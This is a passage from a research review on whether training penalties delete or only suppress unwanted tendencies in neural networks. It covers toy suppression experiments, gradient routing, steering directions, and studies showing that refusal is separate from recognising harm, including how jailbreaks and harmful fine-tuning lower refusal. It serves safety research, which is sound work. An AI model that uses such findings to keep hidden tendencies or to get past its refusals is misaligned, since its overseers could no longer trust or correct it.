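The alternative is to leave the hidden numbers alone and train the network not to output B. Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder and added a penalty on the size of B's output, weighted 16 times as heavily as B's reconstruction error. The output that minimizes this combined loss is 1/17 of B's correct value, which would be smaller but just as informative. Training usually overshot this and drove the output to 0, while A's error didn't change.

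Detection is scored here by AUROC, the chance that an input containing B gets a higher B output than an input without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 100 networks with A and B opposed, the penalised output scored 0.505. Restoring a single number, B's bias, to its value before the penalty raised the score to 0.815. In a matched set of 30 networks, the score before the penalty was 0.853, so restoring the bias recovered most of the loss. The output still didn't report B's strength accurately, and at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, it detected only 35.5% of the inputs with B.

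The frozen encoder guaranteed that the information about B would survive, but the experiment showed that B's influence on its own output survived too. B still pushed its score up, and training had mainly worked by lowering the score's starting point, the bias, so far that the score never reached 0. This is very pure suppression, though reversing it this way requires a saved copy of the old bias.

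They also tried taking the absolute value of B's score instead of cutting off the negative part. The output rose mostly in the wrong cases, so an experimenter who looked only at its size could have mistaken the rise for recovery. Detection fell to 0.159, far below chance, and in all 100 networks A alone produced a higher reading for B than B alone did. Tests for suppressed tendencies in larger models also need to check whether the behaviour appears in the situations that used to trigger it, because a model that misbehaves after someone tampers with it may have recovered its old tendency or may just have been disturbed.

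When A and B overlap, deleting B harms A, but the overlap didn't matter for this kind of recovery. Restoring the bias gave 0.811 with the two at right angles, almost the same as with the two opposed, although B still shared the four dimensions with 14 other features.

The results did depend on the architecture. With an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, detection was 0.787 before the penalty, and restoring the bias raised it only to 0.538. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688, still below the original level because the extra layer had also changed. With a smooth output function in place of ReLU, the penalty shrank B's output about twentyfold, but detection barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851. The smaller output still carried nearly all the information about whether B was present.

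### When the other outputs do the removing

Freezing the encoder is artificial, since ordinary training can change any weight. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn as fast as the decoder, B's contribution to the hidden numbers fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the old bias no longer had any effect, and the detection score was 0.501.

The penalty turned out not to be needed for this effect. They took the 30 networks in which training had silenced B while the encoder was frozen, unfroze the encoder and trained each network in three ways. In the first, only the other 15 outputs counted towards the loss, and B still appeared in the inputs. The second was the same, except that B never appeared. In the third, only B's output counted, including the penalty. They then trained two probes to detect B from the hidden numbers, one linear and one built from decision trees, which can pick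 up more complicated patterns.

| Further training | Size of B's contribution | Linear probe (AUROC) | Tree probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other outputs, B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other outputs, B never in the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training on everything except B's output almost eliminated B's contribution, provided that B still appeared in the inputs, whereas training on B's own output, with its penalty, left most of that contribution in place.

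Training shrinks B's contribution because B interferes with the network's other outputs. In these data B is independent of the other features, so information about B never helps the network report them. But B still changes the shared hidden numbers used to compute those reports, which adds error whenever B appears. *Hidden, Not Deleted* quantifies this in its first theorem, for a simplified case in which the rest of the network stays fixed. The extra error grows with the square of B's contribution, so halving the contribution cuts the error to a quarter, and each training step shrinks the contribution that remains. Any part of B that doesn't affect the other outputs adds no error, so it stays in place.

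This pressure exists in normal training too, but there the network is also trained to report B, which favors keeping B's contribution. In a comparison with the encoder unfrozen and no penalty, the contribution did not shrink on average, though it varied a lot between runs. Once B's output no longer counted in training, nothing opposed the pressure from the other outputs.

Sharing weights makes a feature hard to delete deliberately, but it can also cause deletion. It protects an unwanted feature if that feature helps with tasks that training still rewards, and wears the feature away if it doesn't.

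"Deletion" may be too strong even here. The contribution had fallen to about 1% of its original size and the linear probe did little better than guessing, but the tree probe still scored 0.718. That score fell to 0.506 when Samanta and colleagues added noise at a tenth of the normal level of hidden activity. The tree probe could therefore detect B in the exact hidden activity, but not once the activity was slightly noisy. The theorem may explain why a trace remained, because a quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size never reaches 0. A relearning test would be a fairer test of removal, with a network that had never reported B as the control.

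Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave this way. Their network is tiny and the target is a single known input. Their theorem also assumes that B is independent of the other features, and they note that if it is correlated with them, training can reward part of its contribution. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for motivations. A model's tendency to say what users want to hear, for example, is probably correlated with attention to what users want, which helps with almost everything the model is supposed to do. If so, continued training on good behaviour would preserve much of what produces that tendency.

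### Keeping a skill in its own weights

All of this concerns networks in which ordinary training has already mixed different purposes in the same weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method meant to prevent that mixing. Training normally works out how each weight should change by passing a signal backwards through the network from the loss. Gradient routing blocks or rescales parts of that signal depending on the training example, so that chosen examples change only chosen weights. The whole network still computes the output.

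Their simplest demonstration uses a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed what it learned from the digits 0 to 4 into the first 16 numbers and what it learned from 5 to 9 into the other 16. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, the digits don't separate this way. When a network was trained on only one set of digits, its compression was still good enough to rebuild the other set, presumably because all digits are made of similar strokes.

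For language models, Cloud and colleagues add extra units to some layers, route the unwanted material into those units while training the model from scratch, and then delete the units. They tested this on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its skill at predicting stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands. To see whether the skill would come back, they retrained each model on 64 such stories.

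The strongest alternative to gradient routing, in principle, is to leave the forest stories out of training, which gives something like a control model that never saw them. When every forest story was labelled, the model trained without them was the most resistant to retraining. A conventional method that scrambles an already trained model's internal response to forest stories looked best at first, but retraining undid most of its effect. Gradient routing was about as resistant to retraining as the conventional method once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage gradient routing had done to the model.

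When only some of the forest stories had labels, however, gradient routing beat even the method of leaving the labelled stories out, because a model trained that way still learned about forests from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues explain this by what they call absorption. What the extra units learn from the labelled stories also helps to predict the unlabelled forest stories, so there is little error left to make the rest of the network learn the same thing. But gradient routing also made the model worse on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of material routed.

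They also trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words related to virology into a small region. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.687 on virology texts and by 1.939 on ordinary educational text, so the region was evidently used for much more than virology. A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of this damage. After that and some retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology and 0.032 above it on ordinary text. The removal was therefore partly selective, but most of its initial effect on virology had gone.

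These results are about skill and knowledge. The experiment closest to motivation uses an agent in a five-by-five grid with two target squares, a diamond and a ghost, placed at random. Going to a particular kind of square from anywhere in the grid, across many layouts, is at least a simple version of a motivation. The developers want the agent to go only to the diamond, but in most episodes they can't see which square it reached, and the agent can tell whether they will see.

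One group of agents received ordinary training, with a penalty for reaching the ghost when the developers could see it and a reward for reaching either square when they couldn't. These agents learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to a nearby ghost when unobserved. This shows how easily avoidance becomes attached to the situations in which penalties occur. It doesn't show a penalty failing to remove a tendency, because the training rewarded the agents for reaching unobserved ghosts.

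The routed agents had one module for the diamond square, another for the ghost square, and a third part that set the weight of each. When the developers could see which square an agent had reached, the update changed only the module for that square. In all other episodes, the update changed the whole network as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues switched off the ghost module, and the agents headed for the diamond even in unobserved conditions. With outcomes visible 5% of the time, they did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with outcomes visible six times as often.

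This experiment is decent evidence that tendencies can be separable, since it separated two of them. But the separation came from the training method, so we can't infer from it how separable tendencies are after ordinary training. A developer also needs to know what to separate before training starts and to have at least some labelled examples of it. It is too late to use gradient routing on a finished model with an unwanted motivation, and cutting out the responsible parts afterwards has a poor record. Cloud and colleagues cite a study by Lo and colleagues in which language models quickly relearned concepts that pruning had removed, perhaps because exactly the right parts are hard to find.

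The method is also sensitive to its settings, and it relies on the agent still behaving coherently without the deleted module, which won't be true in general. Cloud and colleagues accept that where capabilities depend on each other, removing one may unavoidably harm the others. They claim only that routing can remove more of a capability with less harm to the others.

### Tendencies as directions

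A tendency in a trained model may still be controllable even if the weights behind it serve other purposes too. In activation steering, researchers push a model's output towards some topic or trait by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to its internal activity while it runs. If adding a direction strengthens a trait, the direction works like a control for it, and deleting the direction might seem to delete the trait.

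Cloud and colleagues made an especially simple control of this kind by training a model while routing what it learned about the word "California" into a single dimension of its internal activity. Adding one number in that dimension was then enough to steer the model towards writing about California. But the words most closely aligned with the dimension also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida", none of which they had routed there. So deleting the dimension to remove California should also make the model somewhat worse at handling the other states.

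Character traits could share directions in the same way. If flattery and bluntness lie at opposite ends of one axis, as A and B do in the small network, then deleting the axis to remove flattery would also remove bluntness. A trait may also be controlled from more than one place. The maze agent's pull towards cheese, for example, seemed to come partly from outside the 11 channels that tracked the cheese. So if steering along a direction changes a trait, that is good evidence that the direction can influence the trait, but much weaker evidence about what would remain after deleting the direction.

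*Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, a short forum post, proposes looking for directions in the weights instead of the activity. In a network, the reinforcement events that build a shard are updates, and each update is a list of changes to the weights. The proposed method is to collect many of these updates during reinforcement learning and train a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each update as a sum of a few of them. Each learned direction would count as one shard.

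If this worked, removal would have a definite meaning, as the toy calculation with the cheese weight and the wall weight shows. Suppose rewards in the open part of the maze originally raised the cheese weight from 0 to 1 and left the wall weight alone, so the shard's direction is (1, 0). Penalties in the open part change the weights by (−1, 0), which reverses the original change and removes the shard. Penalties near the outer wall change them by (−0.2, −0.4), which lowers the cheese weight by only a fifth of its original increase and the wall weight by twice that amount. A developer who knew the shard's direction could tell the two cases apart from the weight changes alone. This would be less reliable in a deep network, because the effect of a given change depends on all the other weights, which also keep changing.

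The post reports no experiment and lists several obstacles. A full set of updates would take an enormous amount of memory, and the autoencoder might have too many weights to train, though there are ways to reduce both problems. The more fundamental difficulty is that each update might not break down into a few directions. The post cites as somewhat encouraging a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a language model's weights. But those few weights could still serve many tendencies at once. If rebuilding a typical update took thousands of directions, there would be no short list of shards to check for any that remained, and the doubt that Ramsey, Stich and Garon raised about 73 numbers would apply to that model too.

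## Must a model still represent a behaviour in order to avoid it?

A network may have to keep representing a behaviour in order to avoid it, wherever it stores the tendency, like the agent that steers around red potions. Information theory gives an exact version of this argument, which requires the network to represent less than the loose version implies.

### At least one bit

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor that forks at the end, and half the time there is a pit on the left. The agent goes left when there is no pit and right when there is one. Let X be whether the pit is there, A the agent's action, and Z all the activations in one of its hidden layers. The mutual information between X and A is the number of bits by which seeing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the pit:

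$$I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X \mid A)$$

H(X) is the observer's uncertainty about X before seeing the action, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty left afterwards. X has two equally likely values, so H(X) is one bit. The agent's turn reveals X, so H(X | A) is zero and I(X;A) is one bit.

If the pit can affect the action only by way of the hidden layer, a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

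$$I(X;Z) \ge I(X;A)$$

The later layers can discard or rearrange what reaches them, but they can't add information about the pit, because they have no other access to it. So the hidden layer must carry the one bit there is to know about the pit, and someone who could read the layer perfectly would always know whether the pit was there. An agent that takes the wrong turn 10% of the time, whether or not there is a pit, needs only about 0.53 bits.

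In the maze network, the full set of 32,768 activations meets the condition about the hidden layer, but the 11 cheese-tracking channels alone don't, because information about the cheese can also pass through the other 117 channels. In a language model, Z has to include the activations for every token of the prompt.

The inequality also doesn't specify what form the information takes. The raw image from the agent's camera satisfies it too, but having that image isn't the same as recognising a pit. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) counts only the information that internal states carry about the environment beyond what the sensors currently show, which excludes cameras. By that standard, a network without memory represents nothing, because it computes everything from its current input. The looser definition used so far, a pattern that carries information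 and that later computation can use, fits such networks better. But the inequality doesn't guarantee that a simple probe will find the pattern.

The agent also doesn't have to represent the hazard as a hazard. A chatbot that refuses every prompt containing the word "kill" will avoid some harmful requests, and its activations will carry some information about harm, because prompts containing that word are often harmful. But it will also refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room, an example from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

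### Avoiding something without noticing it

If the agent in the corridor always turns right, it never falls into the pit either. Its action is the same whatever is on the left, so I(X;A) is zero, and a hidden layer with no information about the pit satisfies the inequality. Likewise, a language model that refuses every request doesn't need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model trained on no Welsh text won't insult anyone in Welsh, even though it has no representation of Welsh insults.

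A model needs a representation only to avoid a behaviour selectively, and it needs to represent only the distinctions on which its action depends. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that if an agent has no information about an event, its internal state is independent of that event, and so are its actions. Such an agent may avoid the event by luck or by a blanket habit, but not case by case.

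People sometimes base a stronger claim on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 and which asserts that regulating a system requires modelling it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) objects that results of this kind rely on strong axioms, cover only specialised and exactly optimal cases, or do not show that a particular internal representation is necessary. Its own theorems show that if an agent facing a whole family of prediction tasks has low average regret, meaning that it performs almost as well as possible on average, then its internal memory must distinguish the situations that the tasks distinguish. This is a reason to expect capable models to have rich representations, including representations of things they never do, but it is not a reason to expect that they want to do those things.

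### Recognising, producing and wanting

A representation in a network can have three different roles. It can let the network recognise a behaviour or the occasion for it, help the network produce the behaviour, and draw the network towards it. People can likewise have some of these capacities without the others. A bank clerk may be able to spot a forged signature without being able to forge one, while a retired forger can do both and may have no wish to forge again. The data-processing inequality concerns only recognition.

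A very small network shows why recognition is not evidence of attraction. Let r be 1 when there is cheese ahead and 0 otherwise, and let the logit for stepping forward be w × r. The cheese attracts the agent if w = 1, repels it if w = −1, and has no effect if w = 0. A probe that reads r is perfectly accurate in all three networks, so its accuracy can't be used to determine whether the cheese attracts the agent.

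The reverse inference, from missing recognition to a missing pull, is safer. If r were missing, nothing in the network could respond to the cheese, so a network that can't recognise something has no pull that depends on noticing it. Agents with memory can also recognise something without responding to it. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) mentions an agent that represents an incoming threat but doesn't react to it.

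To test whether a network is attracted to something it represents, researchers have to change the representation and see which way the behaviour moves. Mini and colleagues did this by editing a single activation in the maze network, which in effect gave it a false cheese location, and the agent often went there. In a network that had learned to avoid cheese, the same edit should drive the agent away from that location, even if a probe could find the cheese equally well in both networks.

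Their other edits are harder to interpret. They made what they call a cheese vector by recording the layer's activations in a maze with the cheese and again without it, then taking the difference. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, across 100 mazes. They found that the subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so the edit may have changed the network's recognition of the cheese and left the motivation to reach it unchanged. The agent's route can't show which of these changed, because an agent that can't see the cheese takes the same route as one that no longer cares about it.

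Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent seek cheese less, but adding it didn't make the agent seek cheese more. Adding a second vector, for the top-right corner, made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to do so. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects. The two tendencies could therefore be adjusted somewhat independently, though each in only one direction.

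Even the best of these tests can miss a surviving motivation. If an agent kept its pull towards cheese but learned an equally strong push away from it, both might respond to the false location and cancel out. The agent would then ignore the edit, just as it would if it had neither.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Language models give the clearest example of recognition being separate from response. Zhao and colleagues studied three chat models, each with seven or eight billion weights. These models receive every request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word. The researchers compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

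They averaged the activations at the end of the request and at the end of the template, separately for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. Then they compared the model's mistakes with these averages. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled the harmful group, and harmless ones that it refused mostly resembled the harmless group. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. Removing the template's final tokens also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 96% to 58.9% in one model and by about 15 and 17 percentage points in the other two.

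Grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They computed a harmfulness direction from the first place and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either direction could make one model refuse nearly all harmless requests. To tell the two apart, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests began to switch the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changes how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction mostly makes it refuse.

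They then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they hadn't seen, but the harmfulness score at the end of the request barely changed. So a developer who probed for harmfulness would get almost the same reading from a model that refuses and from one that complies.

This result concerns a judgement and a behaviour, and it doesn't show that the compliant models were drawn to harm. A general habit of answering questions would explain their compliance equally well. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of them lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score stayed high, but those that used persuasion sometimes made the request register as harmless. A model can therefore accept a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm or because it recognises the harm but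 fails to act on it.

### How well the separation holds up

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the steering test on newer models, with mixed results. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the judgements of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama 3.1 it reversed 23% at first, but none in a later run that matched the size of the edit and included a random direction for comparison.

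His main experiment tests what refusal depends on. He took 42 pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgements in the model OLMo-3, and copied the model's activity on one request in each pair into its processing of the other. He copied only the directions that carry moral content, and measured how much of the effect of a full copy remained.

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
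|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The model's judgement kept drawing on more of the moral content, while refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction could account for. If that is right, OLMo-3 represents far more about right and wrong than it uses to decide whether to refuse. But the sample is small, and a confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo-3 also refuses only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one of the test sets, so there is little refusal behaviour to explain.

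In Llama 3.1, by contrast, moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content broadly. Deleting its refusal direction lowered its accuracy at moral judgement from 75% to about 60%, whereas deleting random directions had little effect. In OLMo-3, the same kind of deletion ended refusals and left judgement almost unchanged. Recognition and avoidance are therefore more separable in some models than in others, and an edit to one can damage the other.

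Multilingual studies also support the separation between detecting harm and refusing. In the model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines, the middle layers detect harm in every language tested, but the model refuses unevenly across languages. The direction for harm is nearly at right angles to the change in activity that accompanies refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for languages with little training data. It uses a harmfulness direction to test whether harm can be read from the activations and whether changing the direction changes refusal.

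### Learning from toxic text

If avoiding something selectively requires recognising it, a model that recognises it better may be easier to train to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained copies of a model with a billion weights from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the training data.

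They expected a benefit because of superposition. They define a feature's entanglement as the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between its direction and that of any other feature. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, rare features were the most entangled, and became less so as more examples of them appeared in training. Deleting the direction of a less entangled feature should disturb other features less. In the billion-weight models, training with 25% forum text made probes for toxicity only about one percentage point more accurate on average, but it also increased the number of places in the network with especially accurate probes, which is where steering works best.

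Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic. The table compares training on clean data with training on data that included 10% forum text, using toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column is the error in predicting ordinary text, where lower is better. DPO is a form of fine-tuning that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.

| Training text | Treatment | Toxigen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Error on ordinary text |
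|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% forum | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% forum | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% forum | DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on forum text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both sets, with almost the same loss of general ability. The comparison was less one-sided at higher strengths. With medium steering, the forum model lost about as much general ability as the clean model did with strong steering, and it was less toxic on one set and slightly more toxic on the other. The forum model had a large advantage after DPO but only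 a small one after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Beyond 10% forum text, the steered models became more toxic again.

Steering only suppresses toxicity, since switching the steering off restores the original model, which scores 49.50 on the first set. The steering results therefore show that a clearer representation of toxicity makes toxicity easier to suppress. DPO changes the weights, so it could remove toxicity, but low toxicity scores alone can't establish that it does. The finding also comes from one small model, concerns a style of output rather than a motivation, and doesn't yet seem to have been directly replicated.

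### Models that never read the material

The opposite approach is to filter the training text so that the model never learns the unwanted thing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on text from which they had removed either medical tokens or whole medical documents. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as a model trained on unfiltered text using 1/7,000 of the computation. The filtered model also scored near chance on medical exam questions.

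Although the filtered models had lost nearly all their medical skill, they could still tell medical text from other text. Probes for this distinction were only slightly less accurate than in an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model filtered by removing medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model filtered by removing whole documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

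They suggest that the token-filtered model succeeds by separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Their evidence is that probes on the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. This fits the information argument well. To refuse all medical questions, a model only has to distinguish medical text from other text, and unfamiliarity is a good enough cue for that. To answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease, it would need to represent a distinction that the filtering had largely prevented it from learning.

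This may also explain why filtering medicine and filtering abuse have such different effects. Rathi and Radford point out that toxic text mostly consists of words that the model has seen in innocent contexts, so unfamiliarity is no help in spotting it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering gave lasting protection against unwanted knowledge of biological threats, but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. It offers the explanation that a model can show such propensities without precise knowledge, and sometimes has to understand the harmful behaviour to resist it. This is speculation, but motivations seem to belong with the propensities. A model can be inclined to flatter its users without having read a single text about flattery. (Image generators may have a similar problem: in *No Safe Dose* (2026), those trained on fully filtered pictures still produced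 some unsafe ones.)

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to testing this for how an AI system tends to act. Removing discussions of misbehaving AI from the training text made models behave better, but adding invented documents about AI behaving well helped more. The paper suggests that the model trained with filtering alone had so little text about AI systems in high-stakes situations that it had probably not learned what makes deception harmful. Such a model may not deceive anyone in ordinary use, but if a task rewarded deception, it would have little basis for recognising the situation as one to avoid.

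## What does a penalty change inside the network, and in what order?

A model that avoids a behaviour selectively must still recognise the situations where it could occur, but it doesn't need to keep the motivation for it. Whether the motivation disappears depends partly on how long the penalty keeps acting on it, and the penalty's effect weakens as the behaviour becomes rarer.

### A penalty that weakens as it works

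Suppose a policy has two actions and picks the unwanted one with probability p. Training gives that action a reward of −1 and the other a reward of 0. By the one-step rule, each time the policy samples the unwanted action, the action's logit changes by −η(1 − p). When the policy samples the other action, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The unwanted action comes up with probability p, so the average change is

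$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = -\eta\,p(1-p)$$

Leaving out the step size η, the average push is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.01, about 25 times weaker. At p = 0.01 the policy tries the action only once in a hundred attempts, so training has little to penalise. Once the behaviour stops turning up altogether, the penalty has no further effect on whatever produced it. (A developer can restore the pressure by making the model continue from the opening of a bad response.)

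The updates slow sharply as the unwanted action becomes rarer. If the other action's logit stays at 0 and η is 0.3, the average update lowers the unwanted action's probability from 50% to 10% in about 45 steps. Reaching 1% takes about 360 steps in total, and reaching 0.1% takes about 3,400.

In the toy maze network, penalties near the outer wall lowered the logit from 1 to 0 but left four fifths of the pull towards cheese intact. Further penalties there keep shrinking the pull, but ever more slowly. When the agent steps towards the cheese only 10% of the time, 36% of the pull remains. The pull reaches zero when the agent steps towards the cheese 1.8% of the time, and lowering the logit from 0 to that point takes about fourteen times as many updates as lowering it from 1 to 0. A developer who stops once the behaviour looks rare enough may therefore leave part of the motivation in place.

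Rewards are usually adjusted by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, but only the division changes the average push against the unwanted action. Subtracting the average makes the penalty on that action smaller, but it also gives the other action a small positive reward, which pushes the unwanted one down by exactly the missing amount. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), makes the average push √(p(1 − p)), which falls only about fivefold between p = 0.5 and p = 0.01.

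That result assumes a very large batch. Many methods normalise rewards within a small group of attempts. If no attempt in a group contains the behaviour, the rewards are all equal and the group contributes nothing to the update.

| Probability of the unwanted action | Plain penalty | Normalised, very large batch | Normalised, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
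| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.0026 |

Normalisation strengthens the push and can slow the fading, but doesn't prevent it. These figures treat the policy as a single logit that nothing else affects. In a real network, the logit depends on weights that other training also changes, so the behaviour can become rarer or more common independently of the penalty.

A penalty on fixed examples doesn't fade in this way. In gradient ascent, a common way of making a language model forget something, developers feed in the unwanted text and lower its log-probability directly. The push on the logit is then 1 − p, where p is the text's probability, so it grows towards 1 as the text becomes less likely. Because the push continues even when the text is already unlikely, it risks damaging the rest of the model.

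### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The arithmetic above covers only the penalty's direct effect, and other training usually continues after the behaviour has stopped. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked what happens to the unused machinery over very long training. They used ordinary supervised training with no penalty, and their main experiment concerns knowledge of an artificial grammar.

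Each string in the grammar starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with an ordered pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens the network reads. Every level has 24 possible symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can recover every earlier symbol from the tokens. The grammar allows about 11 trillion strings. The network has 12.6 million weights and trained on 128 million of those strings, so it couldn't succeed by memorising.

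Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six rules for each symbol and continued training the network only on strings that used the other three.

To measure behaviour, they had the network write strings and counted how often it used a deleted rule, which was about half the time at first. To measure representation, they replaced one kept rule in a string with a deleted synonym and compared the network's hidden activity on the two versions. A score near 1 means the network treats the two versions as equivalent. They also swapped in a different symbol to see how low the score goes when the meaning changes.

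Someone who has stopped writing "couch" can still understand it, and Luo and colleagues also tested whether the network could still interpret deleted rules. They measured its error in predicting the last token of three kinds of string: those that used only kept rules, those that used only deleted rules, and mixed strings. In a mixed string, the branch leading to the last token used kept rules and everything else used deleted ones. The correct last token was therefore one the network still produced, but finding it required interpreting deleted rules earlier in the string.

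The network soon almost stopped using the deleted rules to write strings, and its error on strings made only of them rose at the same time. But the similarity score stayed near 1, and the error on mixed strings fell at first and then stayed close to the lowest achievable value. The score dropped only after orders of magnitude more training, and the error on mixed strings began to rise at about the same time. So for most of the run, the network could use the deleted rules as evidence but hardly ever used them to write.

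The network also showed no renewal of the kind seen in rats. When Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a string written partly with deleted rules, it completed the string almost entirely with the kept rules.

The rules closest to the tokens disappeared from the network's output first. With three rules kept, each level took about √3 (1.7) times as long as the one below it, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues suggest that a rule high in the tree has a weaker effect on any single token, so the first training steps have less mismatch to correct. They consider this argument justified only for the bottom level. When they simplified the network by freezing its response to weight changes at its pretrained form, only the bottom level began to disappear at the predicted time.

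### Why the slow loss looks like noise

Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning at three learning rates (step sizes, η). The time to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, and the time to lose the representations was proportional to 1/η². Tripling the learning rate therefore cut the time the network took to stop using deleted rules to a third, and the time it took to lose their representations to a ninth.

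The two patterns follow from how small movements add up. The training algorithm, Adam, rescales its updates so that each one moves a weight by roughly η, however small the gradient. If successive updates point the same way, t of them move the weight by ηt. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels out and the typical distance is η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore

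$$t_{\text{steady}} = \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} = \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

With η = 0.01 and d = 1, a steady push takes 100 steps and a random walk takes 10,000. Suppression follows the steady pattern, because training on the restricted strings consistently pushes against the deleted rules. The loss of the representations follows the random-walk pattern, which suggests that chance differences between batches of training data gradually moved the weights until the old representations no longer worked. Late in training, the weights' distance from their pretrained values also grew roughly with √t, as it would in a random walk.

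Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate therefore prolongs the period when the behaviour is gone but the representation is intact. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing the behaviour takes ten times as long, but losing the representations takes a hundred times as long.

Continued pressure on the deleted rules might also have destroyed their representations. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the largest, which means the token was about 3,000 times less likely than the top one. The rate of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, as expected once the pressure stops, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before.

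They also added two common extras to the training. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, made the network lose the representations sooner when it was strong enough to act before the random drift did. The other extra pulled every weight back towards its pretrained value and, when strong enough, preserved the representations for the whole run. Neither changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared. Two developers could therefore see behaviour improve equally quickly, even if one model loses the old representations and the other keeps them indefinitely.

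The result fits Samanta and colleagues' finding that feature B's contribution stayed at full size when B never appeared in the inputs. There was likewise no systematic pressure to keep or remove the deleted rules, and the grammar experiment also shows that noise eventually removes what remains of such rules.

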